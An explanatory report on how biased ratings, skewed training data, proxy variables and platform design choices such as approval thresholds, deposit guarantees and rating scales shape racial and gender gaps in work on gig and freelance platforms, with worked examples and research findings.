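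Suppose some passengers give black drivers lower ratings for the same service. Uber averages the ratings and applies one cutoff to everybody, so it would remove more black drivers even if nobody at the company considered race. A company can't lawfully dismiss black workers because its customers prefer white ones, but a rating system can have the same effect.

A few prejudiced passengers could push a driver's average rating below the cutoff, because the cutoff is so close to the top of the scale. Suppose a driver's service would earn an average of 4.70. If 3% of passengers give one star instead of five out of prejudice, the average drops by 0.12 to 4.58, which is below the cutoff.

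The evidence that passengers show bias when they rate drivers was indirect. Rosenblat and colleagues had no access to Uber's ratings, so they relied on studies of biased evaluations by managers and on experiments in online markets. In one experiment, an iPod for sale on Craigslist attracted fewer and lower offers if the photo showed it in a black hand instead of a white one. In another, Airbnb hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with African-American names. These experiments concern whom people choose to deal with, which may differ from how they rate someone after a ride. Rosenblat and colleagues called bias in passengers' ratings "an open empirical question". Cook and colleagues later found that Uber riders rated men and women about equally, but that finding doesn't settle whether ratings differ by race. Other researchers have measured rating gaps on TaskRabbit and Fiverr.

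The argument also applies to platforms that use ratings to rank workers instead of removing them. A low rating caused by prejudice can reduce the worker's own score when the model uses it as a feature, and can also lead the model to predict worse work from similar workers when it is used as a training label.

### Don't ratings also help workers who face prejudice?

Ratings contain information about quality that a platform would lose by ignoring them. Some Uber drivers said they kept their cars clean and were friendly to passengers in large part because they were concerned about their ratings. Clients also need some way to avoid people who do bad work.

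A better reason to keep ratings is that they can displace the stereotypes a client may fall back on when they know nothing about an individual worker. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites research suggesting that firms can hold false beliefs about minority applicants for a long time, and that extra evidence of quality may help.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. A client believes that half of the workers in A are good but only a quarter of those in B, although the true shares are equal. Good workers get five stars from 90% of clients, and other workers get five stars from 60%. If the client sees a worker with ten five-star ratings and updates her beliefs correctly, she should be 98% confident that the worker is good if the worker is from A and 95% if the worker is from B, which reduces the gap from 25 percentage points to three.

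But if one of the ten clients in this calculation gives the worker from B a lower rating out of prejudice, and the new client doesn't know why, that new client's confidence falls to 76% and the gap returns to 22 points. Ratings can therefore help a group if they are less biased than the beliefs they replace, but they don't help newcomers who have none.

The objection is also stronger when the platform shows ratings to clients than when it ranks workers by them. Ratings can correct a client's stereotype only if she looks at the worker's profile. If the platform sorts workers by a slightly biased average rating, she may never get to the profiles of workers from B, however good their reviews are.

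It is also hard to call a prejudiced rating wrong because, as Rosenblat and colleagues note, ratings are meant to be subjective. If a passenger enjoyed a ride less because of the driver's race, a one-star rating accurately reflects her satisfaction. Satisfaction can also depend on more defensible factors that still differ by group, such as whether the driver and passenger share a language. A rating may therefore measure satisfaction better than driving skill, and the platform has to decide which to reward.

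### Missing outcomes

A platform has no evidence about whether a client would have hired a worker she never saw. Its model may be wrong about similar workers, and the records would contain nothing to correct the error.

How much skewed data disadvantages a worker depends largely on how the platform calculates hire rates. Suppose clients are not prejudiced and hire good workers from groups A and B 20% of the time they see them. Over 100 searches, the software shows a typical good worker from A 50 times and one from B 10 times, so they average 10 and 2 hires. If the platform divides hires by all 100 searches, their hire rates are 10% and 2%, but if it divides by the searches in which each worker appeared, both rates are 20%.

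Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show mathematically that a model inherits bias from the people who selected its training data if its developers train it to predict the human decision itself, or if they count missing outcomes as failures. A model that predicts hires is an example of the first case.

The bias can reverse, however, if a model predicts how well people perform and learns only from those who got the job. Suppose clients hire anyone from group A with a decent profile, but hire people from group B only if they also impress on a video call that the platform doesn't record. The people hired from B will then perform better, on average, than people hired from A with the same profiles. The model is trained only on the profiles and the results, so it gives everyone in B with such a profile a higher score than people in A with the same profile. This depends on an unbiased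 measure of performance, and may not happen if the measure is a star rating from the same prejudiced clients.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, which reports a field experiment in hiring software engineers, argues that a model trained on human screening is more likely to reduce bias than to eliminate it. Inconsistent screeners could help, because they sometimes let through people they would usually reject, and the model can learn from those people's results.

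More searches with the same ranking would not fill the gap, because the ranking determines which outcomes the platform records. The platform has to show clients some workers it would otherwise have left out. Li and colleagues tested this idea with data on applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared two models for choosing whom to interview. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added credit for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same prediction, it ranked the one with less evidence higher.

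| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model that values uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

The model that gave weight to uncertainty selected nearly six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that the standard model did, and its estimated hire rate was only five points lower. Both models selected a larger share of women than the recruiters had. However, the company never used either model to choose interviewees. Applicants it had not interviewed had no outcomes, so Li and colleagues estimated the hire rates partly from applicants with similar résumés. The label was also the company's own hiring decision, so any prejudice among its interviewers would remain in the results.

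### Old patterns of who did which job

Even records that are complete and free of prejudiced decisions can describe a job market that no longer exists. If nearly all the app developers on a platform ten years ago were men, nearly all its successful app developers from that time will be men too, even if clients treated everyone fairly. A model trained to find people who resemble previously successful workers may then favor traits those men shared that have nothing to do with programming.

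Rieke and Bogen report that a résumé-screening company found that its model treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. The best-known case is Amazon's experimental hiring tool. According to *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*, the tool's training data made male applicants appear preferable because Amazon had hired more men. Li and colleagues add that the tool penalized résumés containing the word "women", such as one listing the applicant as captain of a women's rowing team.

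Past hiring patterns also affect which jobs a worker sees. Suppose a woman can do both programming and translation, but clients have mostly hired her as a translator. Collaborative filtering will keep showing her translation jobs. Each of those jobs may suit her, but she will see fewer programming jobs.

Adding ten more years of old records would only reinforce these patterns. Newer records help if people have since moved into different jobs, but not if the same habits produced those records.

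Old habits may have persisted after a rule change at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In 2021, the company removed candidates' names and photos from its recruiters' search results. In 2023, it introduced a recommender trained on candidates' replies to recruiters who had contacted them about jobs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 jobs at the company, where Kaya works. When recruiters ignored the recommendations and searched on their own, they contacted women at 81% of the rate for men. In the recommender's lists, shortened to match the number of people the recruiters contacted, women appeared at 70% of the rate for men.

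Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos, but they did not test this. Jobindex did not retrain the model during the 27-month study, so any bias it had already learned would have remained. The model bases its scores on the text of job advertisements and CVs, so a bias toward men would have to depend on something in that text. The figures also have other possible explanations. The rates are based on everyone with a CV online, so women would appear less often if more of the vacancies were in fields with few women. Recruiters also chose when to ignore the software, so the 81% comes from a different mix of jobs than the 70%.

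## How can a system sort by gender or race without being told them?

A model that reads only the text of CVs can still favour men if something in that text differs between men and women. This may have happened at Jobindex. A feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it is called a proxy variable. Protected characteristics are traits, such as gender, race or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. Some job boards have used the gender that people declare, but a system with good enough proxies can sort by gender without it.

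Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, made this problem widely known among lawyers. They argue that discrimination by software is almost always an unintended result of how it is used rather than a programmer's choice. If clients hired women less often, training will tend to give a lower weight to any feature more common among women, even if no one knows about the connection.

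### Deleting the group from the records

In the earlier example, prejudiced clients hired the 300 good workers in group A with a probability of 0.20 and the 200 equally good workers in group B with a probability of 0.16. Suppose the platform deletes group membership before training the model but keeps its record of when people work. In group B, 60% of the good workers work only in the evening, compared with 20% in group A. Evening workers are as good as anyone else, and clients don't care about their hours.

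| Good workers | From A | From B | Average chance of a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening only | 60 | 120 | 0.173 |
| Other hours | 240 | 80 | 0.190 |

Two thirds of the evening workers are in B, so evening workers have a lower hire rate in the records:

(60 × 0.20 + 120 × 0.16) / 180 = 0.173

The model isn't given each worker's group, so it gives every evening worker 0.173 and everyone else 0.190. The average score is then 0.187 in A and 0.180 in B. Removing the group from the model's inputs has cut the gap between the averages from 0.04 to 0.007. But if the platform shows clients only workers who score at least 0.19, it shows them 80% of the good workers in A and 40% of those in B, a difference that an auditor who compared only averages might miss.

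If the software fills ten places at random from the workers above the cut-off, group B gets 2.5 of them on average, while its share of the good workers would give it four. Group B is still better off than when the model had the group labels and listed the first B worker on page 31.

The model also scores the 60 evening workers in A too low, because they share a working pattern with people whom some clients reject. Clients would hire these workers as readily as anyone else in A. The 80 workers in B who work other hours benefit, because the model scores them at 0.190 when their real chance is 0.16.

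The cut-off has such a large effect here because the workers are identical in every other way. If scores also varied for reasons such as price and experience, with the standard deviation of 0.04 used earlier, B would get about 3.2 of the ten places. It would then lose less than one of the ten places because of the proxy.

A second proxy makes the bias worse. Suppose 60% of B and 20% of A also work only from a phone, and that within each group, working only from a phone is unrelated to hours. Without the extra variation in scores, the model now ranks the workers with neither trait first, 192 from A and 32 from B. B's average falls to 1.4 places out of ten.

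### What a platform's records can reveal

Most features that could act as proxies for gender or race also have a legitimate use. The table lists eight that platforms may record. Links marked as conjecture are plausible guesses that data might confirm or refute.

| Feature | What it can legitimately predict | What it may reveal | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing about the work | Gender, ethnicity | Measured |
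| Location | Travel time, local demand | Race, ethnicity | Measured together with names |
| Hours online | Availability when a client needs someone | Gender, childcare | Measured for interruptions to work |
| Response speed | How soon a client gets an answer | Gender, childcare | Measured for finishing tasks, conjecture for replies |
| Acceptance rate | Whether the worker will take the job | Gender, safety concerns | Indirect evidence |
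| Gaps in activity | Whether the worker is still active | Parenthood, illness, disability | Conjecture |
| Language | How well worker and client will communicate | Ethnicity, migration | Conjecture about its strength |
| Device | Whether the worker can do tasks that need a large screen | Age, income | Conjecture |

Names are the easiest clue to remove, because a platform can hide them from its model without losing anything useful. Kaya and Bogers assigned a gender to Jobindex users who had not given one by looking up their first names in a table of about 600,000 names and genders. Surnames vary more in how much they reveal about ethnicity. According to US census figures in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023), someone called Lopez has a 93% chance of being Hispanic, while someone called Smith has a 71% chance of being white and a 23% chance of being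 Black.

Location is a harder case because a client who needs a wardrobe moved has good reason to want someone nearby. Fabris and colleagues point out that discrimination has shaped where people live and which areas public transport serves, so a preference for short journeys may favour some racial and ethnic groups over others.

The best evidence from a crowd work platform concerns working patterns. *The gender wage gap in an online labor market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023) analysed two million tasks on Mechanical Turk. Men and women chose similar tasks and had similar experience, but women earned 20% less per hour on average. Women interrupted their work more often, so they took longer over tasks. An earlier version (Adams-Prassl, 2020) attributed half of the pay gap to the scheduling of work. A follow-up survey found that the differences were concentrated among workers with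 children.

A recommender that rewarded quick completion on such a platform would therefore probably favour men, particularly over mothers. Rewarding quick replies to messages may have the same effect, since a parent who breaks off work to collect a child also stops answering clients. But the Mechanical Turk result doesn't establish this link for replies. It also concerns interruptions within working time, not breaks of several months.

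Acceptance rates may differ by gender. *Avoiding the South Side and the Suburbs* (Thebault-Spieker, Terveen and Hecht, 2015), a controlled study of local tasks in the Chicago area, found that workers' pay demands depended on the distance to a task and how well-off the area was, and workers mentioned safety as a key concern. A blog post about the study, titled *Thebault-Spieker*, reports that women's average willingness to do a task was 20% lower than men's. If women turn down more of the tasks a platform offers them out of caution, a score based on acceptance rate will rate them as less reliable. However, willingness in a study isn't an acceptance rate on a live platform, and women might accept as many tasks as men if a platform offered them tasks in places they considered safe.

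The remaining links are based on reasoning. A long gap in activity might mean that a worker's skills are out of date, but it might also mean that she had a baby or was ill. Fabris and colleagues note that the languages listed in a CV may correlate strongly with some migration backgrounds. Fluency in the client's language matters for copywriting but much less for labelling images. Editing spreadsheets is hard on a phone, and people who own no other device may be younger or poorer than average.

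### How much can a model work out from everything together?

In the example with two proxies, each new feature made the groups easier to tell apart. Barocas and Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where membership of a protected group is encoded in other data. In theory, with enough such features that each add independent information, a model can identify someone's group with near certainty.

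Prince and Schwarcz (2020) conclude in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that withholding the most intuitive proxies does little good, because AI will find less intuitive ones. Research on Boston mortgage applications, cited by Cheng and colleagues, offers some support for this, since ordinary inputs to loan pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did. A platform that deleted ZIP codes because they are a well-known proxy could leave a stronger one in place.

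But Cheng and colleagues' own results count against the most alarming version of the theory. They tried to predict the self-reported race of 5.2 million US patients from their medical records. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models using only names and locations had an average AUC of 0.89 across racial groups. Adding more than 1,000 features, including insurance, diagnoses and procedures, raised it only to 0.91. Models without names and locations always did worse than those that included them.

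The theory fails here because real features overlap, so a second diagnosis mostly repeats what the first revealed. If the same holds on crowd work platforms, removing names and precise locations would make race considerably harder to infer. But health records are a poor guide to how easily gender can be inferred on a freelance platform, where working hours and fields of work may reveal more. A system can also do harm when its guesses are far from certain, as in the evening example, where the AUC is only 0.70.

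The 1,000 features were also structured entries such as codes and measurements, while freelance profiles are largely free text. Cheng and colleagues mention a study in which models distinguished Black from white patients using doctors' notes, with an AUC as high as 0.83, although more than 40 physicians given the same notes could not. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that language models could still identify gender better than chance after researchers had neutralized the implicit cues in the letters. Upwork's Uma draws on client reviews and profile descriptions, which may contain similar cues, but these studies don't show whether Uma responds to them.

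### Proxies do most harm when the labels are biased

A proxy is harmless if it doesn't help the model predict who gets hired. If clients hired equally good workers from A and B at the same rate, evening workers would be hired as often as everyone else, and the model would give their hours no weight.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They added label bias to datasets often used in fairness research by changing some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. They then trained models without the protected characteristic and tested them on unaltered records. The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is measured among people with good outcomes.

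| Dataset and groups compared | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with accurate labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Folktables (employment), white people and others | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

With strong proxies, the model could identify whose labels had been changed, and it lowered its predictions mainly for women. With weak ones, it also lowered them for the advantaged group, just as prejudice against B harmed the evening workers in A. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but when Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, the effect of the label bias weakened.

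Underrepresentation mattered much less. In most of the datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data left the gap roughly unchanged. A platform with limited time might therefore do better to examine its labels and proxies than to collect more records of the same kind.

### How to test for proxies

One test is to train a second model to predict gender or race from the features that the recommender uses. An AUC near 0.5 means that the features reveal little, and one near 1 means that deleting gender or race from the data achieved almost nothing. The test can also detect features that are revealing only in combination, such as hours and device. However, a high AUC does not show that the recommender actually uses this information.

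An average can also miss a revealing detail. Few women belong to a women's rowing team, so membership barely correlates with gender across a whole platform, but almost everyone who lists it is a woman. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such cases. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, flags a feature if the group's share among people with any one value, or range of values, reaches a threshold:

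threshold = k × p / (1 − p + k × p)

Here p is the group's share of everyone in the data, and k is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Evening work is three times as common in B, which makes up 40% of the good workers. If k is 3, the threshold is 67%, and evening work just reaches it. If k is 10, the threshold rises to 87%, so evening work falls below it and is treated as harmless. Sharma leaves the choice of k to the company.

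The formula is meant to protect small groups. If a company flagged a value only when at least 95% of the people who had it belonged to the group, the value would need to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group made up half the pool, but 614 times as common if the group made up 3%.

The other main test is to change one feature and compare the outputs. An auditor takes an evening worker's profile, changes only the hours, and sees the score rise from 0.173 to 0.190. This shows that the model uses working hours, which the prediction test can't show. A matched-profile test that changed only the worker's group would miss this effect.

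Changing features one at a time can understate the bias when there are several proxies. In the example with evening and phone work, a worker with both traits scores 0.166. Changing only her hours raises the score to 0.180, while changing both traits raises it to 0.194. An auditor also has to avoid impossible profiles, such as a worker who is online only in the evening but answers every message at noon.

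An auditor can't use either test to check whether a feature tracks gender without data on gender. Jobindex stopped recording gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from names. Such guesses introduce errors. Sharma notes that using estimated group membership pulls the results towards the average, which can make a real proxy look too weak to flag, and recommends lowering the threshold to compensate.

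### Searching for hidden links in task assignment

Both tests require the auditor to choose a group first. In a thesis on crowdsourcing, El Atie (2018) looked for unequal task assignment without fixing the groups in advance. She traces such inequality to hidden associations between workers' qualifications for a task and attributes such as gender, ethnicity or location. For instance, a client who requires a 95% approval rate might select mostly workers of one nationality without ever mentioning nationality.

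*Exploring Fairness of Ranking in Online Job Marketplaces* (Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and colleagues, 2019) describes software that splits workers by one protected characteristic after another and looks for the set of groups whose scores differ most. It measures the difference between two groups as the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. A program that tried every possible split with six characteristics had not finished after two days, so the paper's faster methods split workers by the characteristic that produces the largest difference at each step.

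In tests on simulated workers, the scoring rule was deliberately set to give men scores above 0.8 and women scores below 0.2. One version of the search correctly split the workers by gender alone and found a difference of 0.80. It also detected a rule that favoured men among Americans and women among most other nationalities, which a simple comparison of men and women could miss.

However, the search can also find differences that are due to chance. In another simulation, workers' characteristics and qualifications were random, so there was no real link between them, but the methods still reported average differences of about 0.15 to 0.26. Splitting a few hundred or a few thousand people by six characteristics leaves some tiny groups, which differ by chance. An auditor would need to shuffle the characteristics among real workers, run the search again, and count only differences larger than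 those in the shuffled data.

Comparing scores can also miss harm that ranking causes. In the evening example, the distance between A and B is only 0.007, although the cut-off halves B's chances relative to A's. The simulations are evidence about the method, not about any platform. Amer-Yahia has since applied the method to data on 2,182 Taskrabbit workers.

### When a proxy also matters for the job

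Deleting evening work from the model in the example would be an easy decision, because the model would lose no information about which workers are good. Within group A, evening workers and others have the same hire rate, 0.20, and within group B both have 0.16, so working hours predict hires only because they reveal the group. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition that reserves the word "proxy" for features of this kind.

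In their 2015 testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay in a job. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv left distance out because it knew that distance could track race as a result of residential segregation, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must be linked to a protected group before it is worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it.

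They also argue that the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging protected groups is to make decisions less accurate overall, in a passage quoted by *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). This is right if the feature predicts good work and nothing else can replace it, but too strong where the labels are biased, because accuracy then partly means agreement with prejudiced clients. Measuring the quality itself better, such as with a skills test, could also make some proxies unnecessary.

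Removing a proxy may also leave most of the gap in place. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) corrected every decision its method had flagged as biased in the Adult income data. Women's rate of favourable decisions rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The correction neutralized only the explicit proxies, and features labelled as merit, such as education and hours worked, still differed between men and women.

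Deleting clues to workers' gender can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a worker completed 40 jobs in two years and then took a year off with a baby. If the platform deletes the gap from her record but keeps the date she joined, she appears to have completed 40 jobs in three years, which makes her look less in demand than she was. Similarly, removing every clue to a candidate's gender from the recommendation letters would also hide some of her strengths and important experience.

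Whether a filter on working hours is justified depends on the job. If a client needs someone to take calls at 10 a.m., the filter excludes 60% of the good workers in B and 20% of those in A, but the client has a sound reason for it. If the job is a translation due in a week, the filter excludes the same people for no reason connected with the work. Courts have their own tests of whether a requirement is relevant to a job, but a platform can avoid part of the problem by using working hours only for jobs that depend on them. It can't do that if it uses a single formula that rewards availability or speed for every job.

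## How do a platform's design choices affect who gets work?

A design standard is a rule or default that a platform applies to everyone, such as a formula that rewards speed on every job, a rating scale, an approval threshold or the goal of a ranking. These standards can cause one group to lose more work than another even if the platform's training data is perfect.

Karen Levy and Solon Barocas argue that platforms can't give up their control over how users meet, so even design choices made without considering discrimination affect how much of it occurs (abstract of *Designing Against Discrimination in Online Markets*, 2018, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Article on Designing Platforms–Like Uber, Airbnb–to Prevent Discrimination*). Notes from a talk on the article, Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Bias and Diversity I* (2017), list ten categories of design choice in three groups: setting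 policies, structuring interactions, and monitoring what users do. The choices that structure interactions have the most direct effect on job recommendations, because they determine who can find whom and what each side learns about the other.

A worker gets a job only after passing several stages:

P(job) = P(eligible) × P(seen | eligible) × P(hired | seen)

Small losses at each stage multiply. If workers in group B pass each of these three stages at 90% of the rate for group A, they end up with 73% as many jobs per person. That is below the 80% threshold in the American four-fifths rule of thumb, even though each stage on its own is above it.

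### What a profile shows

The travel site Expedia confirms bookings before hotels see a guest's name or photo. Airbnb originally showed hosts both and let them refuse guests. Luca (2025) describes in *Designing Online Information Environments* how this design made discrimination possible, and adds that the discrimination was most pronounced among hosts who had never had a Black guest. Airbnb later hid guests' photos until after the booking decision and encouraged "instant book", which lets guests book without the host's approval.

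Crowd work platforms differ in what they show clients about workers. Mechanical Turk identified workers only by a string of letters and numbers, while freelance platforms commonly show names, photos and countries. Photos can affect whom clients hire. *Online Appendices for When "Signals" Boomerang*, which reviews research on freelance platforms, cites Troncoso and Luo (2023), who found that clients more often hire freelancers who "look the part", although looks don't correlate strongly with how well they do the job.

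Hiding information can also backfire. Levy's example in the talk was "Ban the Box", a campaign to remove questions about criminal records from US job application forms. It led to worse outcomes for people of colour, because some employers who could no longer see applicants' records guessed them from their race.

Suppose 90% of workers in group A and 80% in group B finish their jobs on time. If a client can guess workers' groups from their names but can't see their records, she has a reason to prefer everyone in A, including those who are always late. If the platform hides both names and records, she has no reason to prefer either group, but she can't tell who will be late. If it shows her records instead of names, she can pick the punctual workers from both groups. So hiding names helps most when the platform also gives clients good information about each worker.

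Experiments support the value of such information. *No matter what the name, we're all the same?*, a study of discrimination in ridesharing, cites a field experiment on Airbnb by Cui and colleagues in which a review on a guest's page could reduce discrimination against African-Americans. Guests differ from workers, though, because a host mainly needs to know that they will behave. The appendices also cite a field experiment by Heller and Kessler (2024), in which recommendation letters improved young Americans' results in the job market, and a study by Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2022), in which certificates raised freelancers' chances of being hired. The effect was smaller for experienced workers, which suggests that a certificate can partly replace the record a newcomer lacks.

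Anonymity would disadvantage some workers. Luca and co-authors found that restaurants got more calls, delivery orders and visits after Yelp labelled them as Black-owned, and much of the increase seemed to come from white customers. The effect was larger in areas with less racial bias, so a similar label on a freelance platform could help workers in some markets and harm them in others. The appendices also list a study by Chan and Wang (2017) in which clients of an online labour platform favoured women, so hiding gender there could have reduced the work women got.

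The best compromise is probably to hide workers' names and photos until the client has made a shortlist and to show verified skills and work history from the start, although newcomers would still have little to show.

### A guarantee that hurt the workers who offered it

*When “Signals” Boomerang* (2026), by Chenhui Guo and three co-authors, examines a feature meant to help freelancers stand out by letting them attach a deposit of their own money to a bid. The platform suggested 10% of the bid, according to *Q&A*, an interview with Guo (Livingston, 2026). Workers got the deposit back if the client chose someone else or if they completed the job satisfactorily. If they failed to complete it satisfactorily, the platform gave the money to charity.

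The guarantee feature had the opposite of its intended effect, making bids less likely to win. Guo and his co-authors analysed 669,728 bids on 87,236 jobs, of which 7.4% won. After adjusting for who chose to offer a guarantee, they found that offering one lowered a bid's chance of winning by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. When they compared bids by the same worker with and without a guarantee, the drop was 1.8 points. Larger deposits made clients more reluctant, and even clients seeing a guarantee for the first time reacted badly.

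Guo's explanation is that clients wondered why a worker needed the extra proof. The deposit also did not compensate clients for bad work. On average, clients were right to be wary, because workers who had offered guarantees got ratings about one point lower out of ten, took longer, and got fewer repeat jobs. Workers with middling reputations used guarantees most, since those with excellent ratings had less to gain.

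For newcomers, though, clients' suspicion of guarantees looks mostly mistaken. Among hired workers with middling reputations, those who had offered a guarantee got ratings 1.75 points lower than those who hadn't. Among hired workers with no previous ratings, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Yet clients penalized unrated workers for offering a guarantee at least as much as they penalized workers with middling reputations. The study doesn't compare workers by gender or race, but the penalty would most affect any group with many newcomers.

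Other signals have worked better. *Buyer Uncertainty About Seller Capacity* found that workers who could tell clients they had time for more work received more invitations. The appendices also cite a study in which a platform's own money-back guarantees strongly steered clients towards the sellers they covered. These guarantees protected the client, and sellers did not have to look desperate by volunteering for them.

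A client can avoid the stigma by requiring a deposit from everyone. *Buyer-Side Institution-Based Trust-Building Mechanisms*, a study of a Chinese freelance platform, found that jobs that required a guarantee attracted fewer but higher-quality freelancers. But such a rule would also exclude good workers who can't afford the deposit.

### Approval thresholds and country filters

Clients on Mechanical Turk could filter workers by approval rate, which depended on the judgement of earlier clients. *Unfairness by Design?* (Fieseler, Bucher and Hoffmann, 2017) describes how a client could reject finished work without paying or giving a reason. Each rejection automatically counted against the worker's reputation, and she had little recourse. *Resilience through resistance* cites figures showing that 86% of microtask workers and 34% of freelance workers had had work rejected, and many thought the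 rejections unjustified.

A minimum approval rate can turn a small difference in rejections into a large difference in access to work. Suppose workers in groups A and B are equally good, but clients reject 3% of A's tasks and 5% of B's. A client then admits only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%.

| Completed tasks | Workers in A who qualify | Workers in B who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 60% |
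| 100 | 92% | 62% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 54% |

A gap of two percentage points in rejection rates leads to a gap of 30 points in eligibility after 100 tasks and about 46 points after 1,000. As their records grow longer, almost all workers in group A recover from bad luck, while workers in group B stay close to the cutoff. With only ten tasks, a single rejection is enough to exclude anyone.

Clients on Mechanical Turk couldn't see a worker's race, so direct prejudice is an unlikely cause of any racial gap there. More likely causes are unclear instructions that confuse people reading in a second language, or time limits that some workers can't meet. A short test on the task itself would give the client better evidence of whether someone can do it, although the test would need clear instructions too.

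A country filter is harsher, because workers cannot get past it however good their record is. Some clients write the restriction into the job post. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) quote a post that began, "This job is not for people from Bangladesh and Pakistan". Other clients used softer wording, such as saying they preferred Filipinos.

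Even without a filter, clients often favour some countries. JustJobs Network (2016), a research organization, found that workers in less developed countries were 42% less likely to win contracts from clients in Spain on the largest Spanish-speaking freelance portal. This figure is adjusted for the workers' asking prices and recorded characteristics.

A preference for workers from certain countries could be reasonable if they did better work for the client, but data from the guarantee study give little evidence that they do. Bids from the client's own country were about three percentage points more likely to win, a large difference when only 7.4% of all bids won. But once hired, these workers got ratings at most about 0.2 points higher out of ten. Ratings are only a rough check, and part of the preference might reflect easier communication or payment, which ratings may not capture.

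Clients may also judge a whole country by a few people. The appendices summarize a study by Leung (2018), in which a bad experience on a similar job made clients less likely to hire from that country again. Filtering by country can make this habit permanent, because the client never meets the workers who might change her mind.

Some location restrictions are justified. A survey of Spanish voters needs people in Spain, and a client with confidential medical files may have to keep them in one country. A platform could ask clients to give such a reason before it turns on the location filter. Levy and Barocas use the term "prompting" for steps like this, which ask users to reflect as they make a decision.

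### Five stars or a thumb

The best evidence that one design standard can close a racial gap comes from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied it in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Without announcing the change, the platform replaced its one-to-five-star worker ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that the platform then asked customers whether they would use the worker again.

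The researchers analysed 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. The table shows how often each group got the top rating and what non-white workers earned.

| | Five stars | Thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Best mark, white workers | 86.9% | 95.9% |
| Best mark, non-white workers | 83.4% | 95.4% |
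| Earnings of non-white workers per dollar earned by white workers | 91 cents | No gap |

A difference of 0.07 stars could affect income this much because the platform gave workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Biased ratings therefore lowered pay without a recommender being involved. Among workers who joined after the switch, the researchers found no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

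The researchers argue that a five-star scale lets a customer mark someone down slightly while still feeling generous. Four stars sounds like praise, but it is a poor rating on a platform where most people get five. A customer with only two options has to rate good work as bad to express the same bias, and few do.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports online experiments that support this. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, but these beliefs had less influence on a thumbs-up scale. Telling such participants to think only about whether the work was good or bad also helped, even on the five-star scale. So the number of options may matter less than how clearly customers understand the question.

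The platform changed the rating scale for everyone at once, so the researchers compared ratings before and after the change instead of assigning customers to scales at random. The experiments make other causes less likely but can't rule them out. The study covered only male workers on one platform, and the researchers call for replication. The Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre at the University of Toronto, notes that the effect on discrimination by gender, age or disability is still unknown.

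Part of the improvement also comes from thumbs-down ratings being rare. With five-star ratings, non-white workers got less than the top rating 27% more often than white workers (16.6% against 13.1%). With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, they got less than the top rating 12% more often (4.6% against 4.1%). This gap of half a percentage point barely affects pay based on a worker's average rating, but it could put more non-white workers on later pages if a platform sorted workers by their share of thumbs-up. Nobody has yet shown that changing the scale would equalize recommendations as it equalized pay.

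A two-point scale also does little to stop openly hostile ratings. A customer who would have given one star out of prejudice can still give a thumbs-down, which sharply lowers the score of a worker with few ratings. One thumbs-down in five ratings leaves a new worker at 80%.

The study seems to conflict with earlier advice to ask customers for more detail, but both try to make ratings less vague, and a platform can combine them. Barocas gave that advice in the 2017 talk, where he called Uber's five stars "very coarse and therefore more vulnerable" to prejudice. *New Report Highlights Discrimination Issues in Online Platforms*, from the National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights group, recommends the same. Botelho and co-authors suggest several yes-or-no questions about defined criteria, such as whether the worker arrived on time. Customers could also leave detailed comments that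 don't affect pay.

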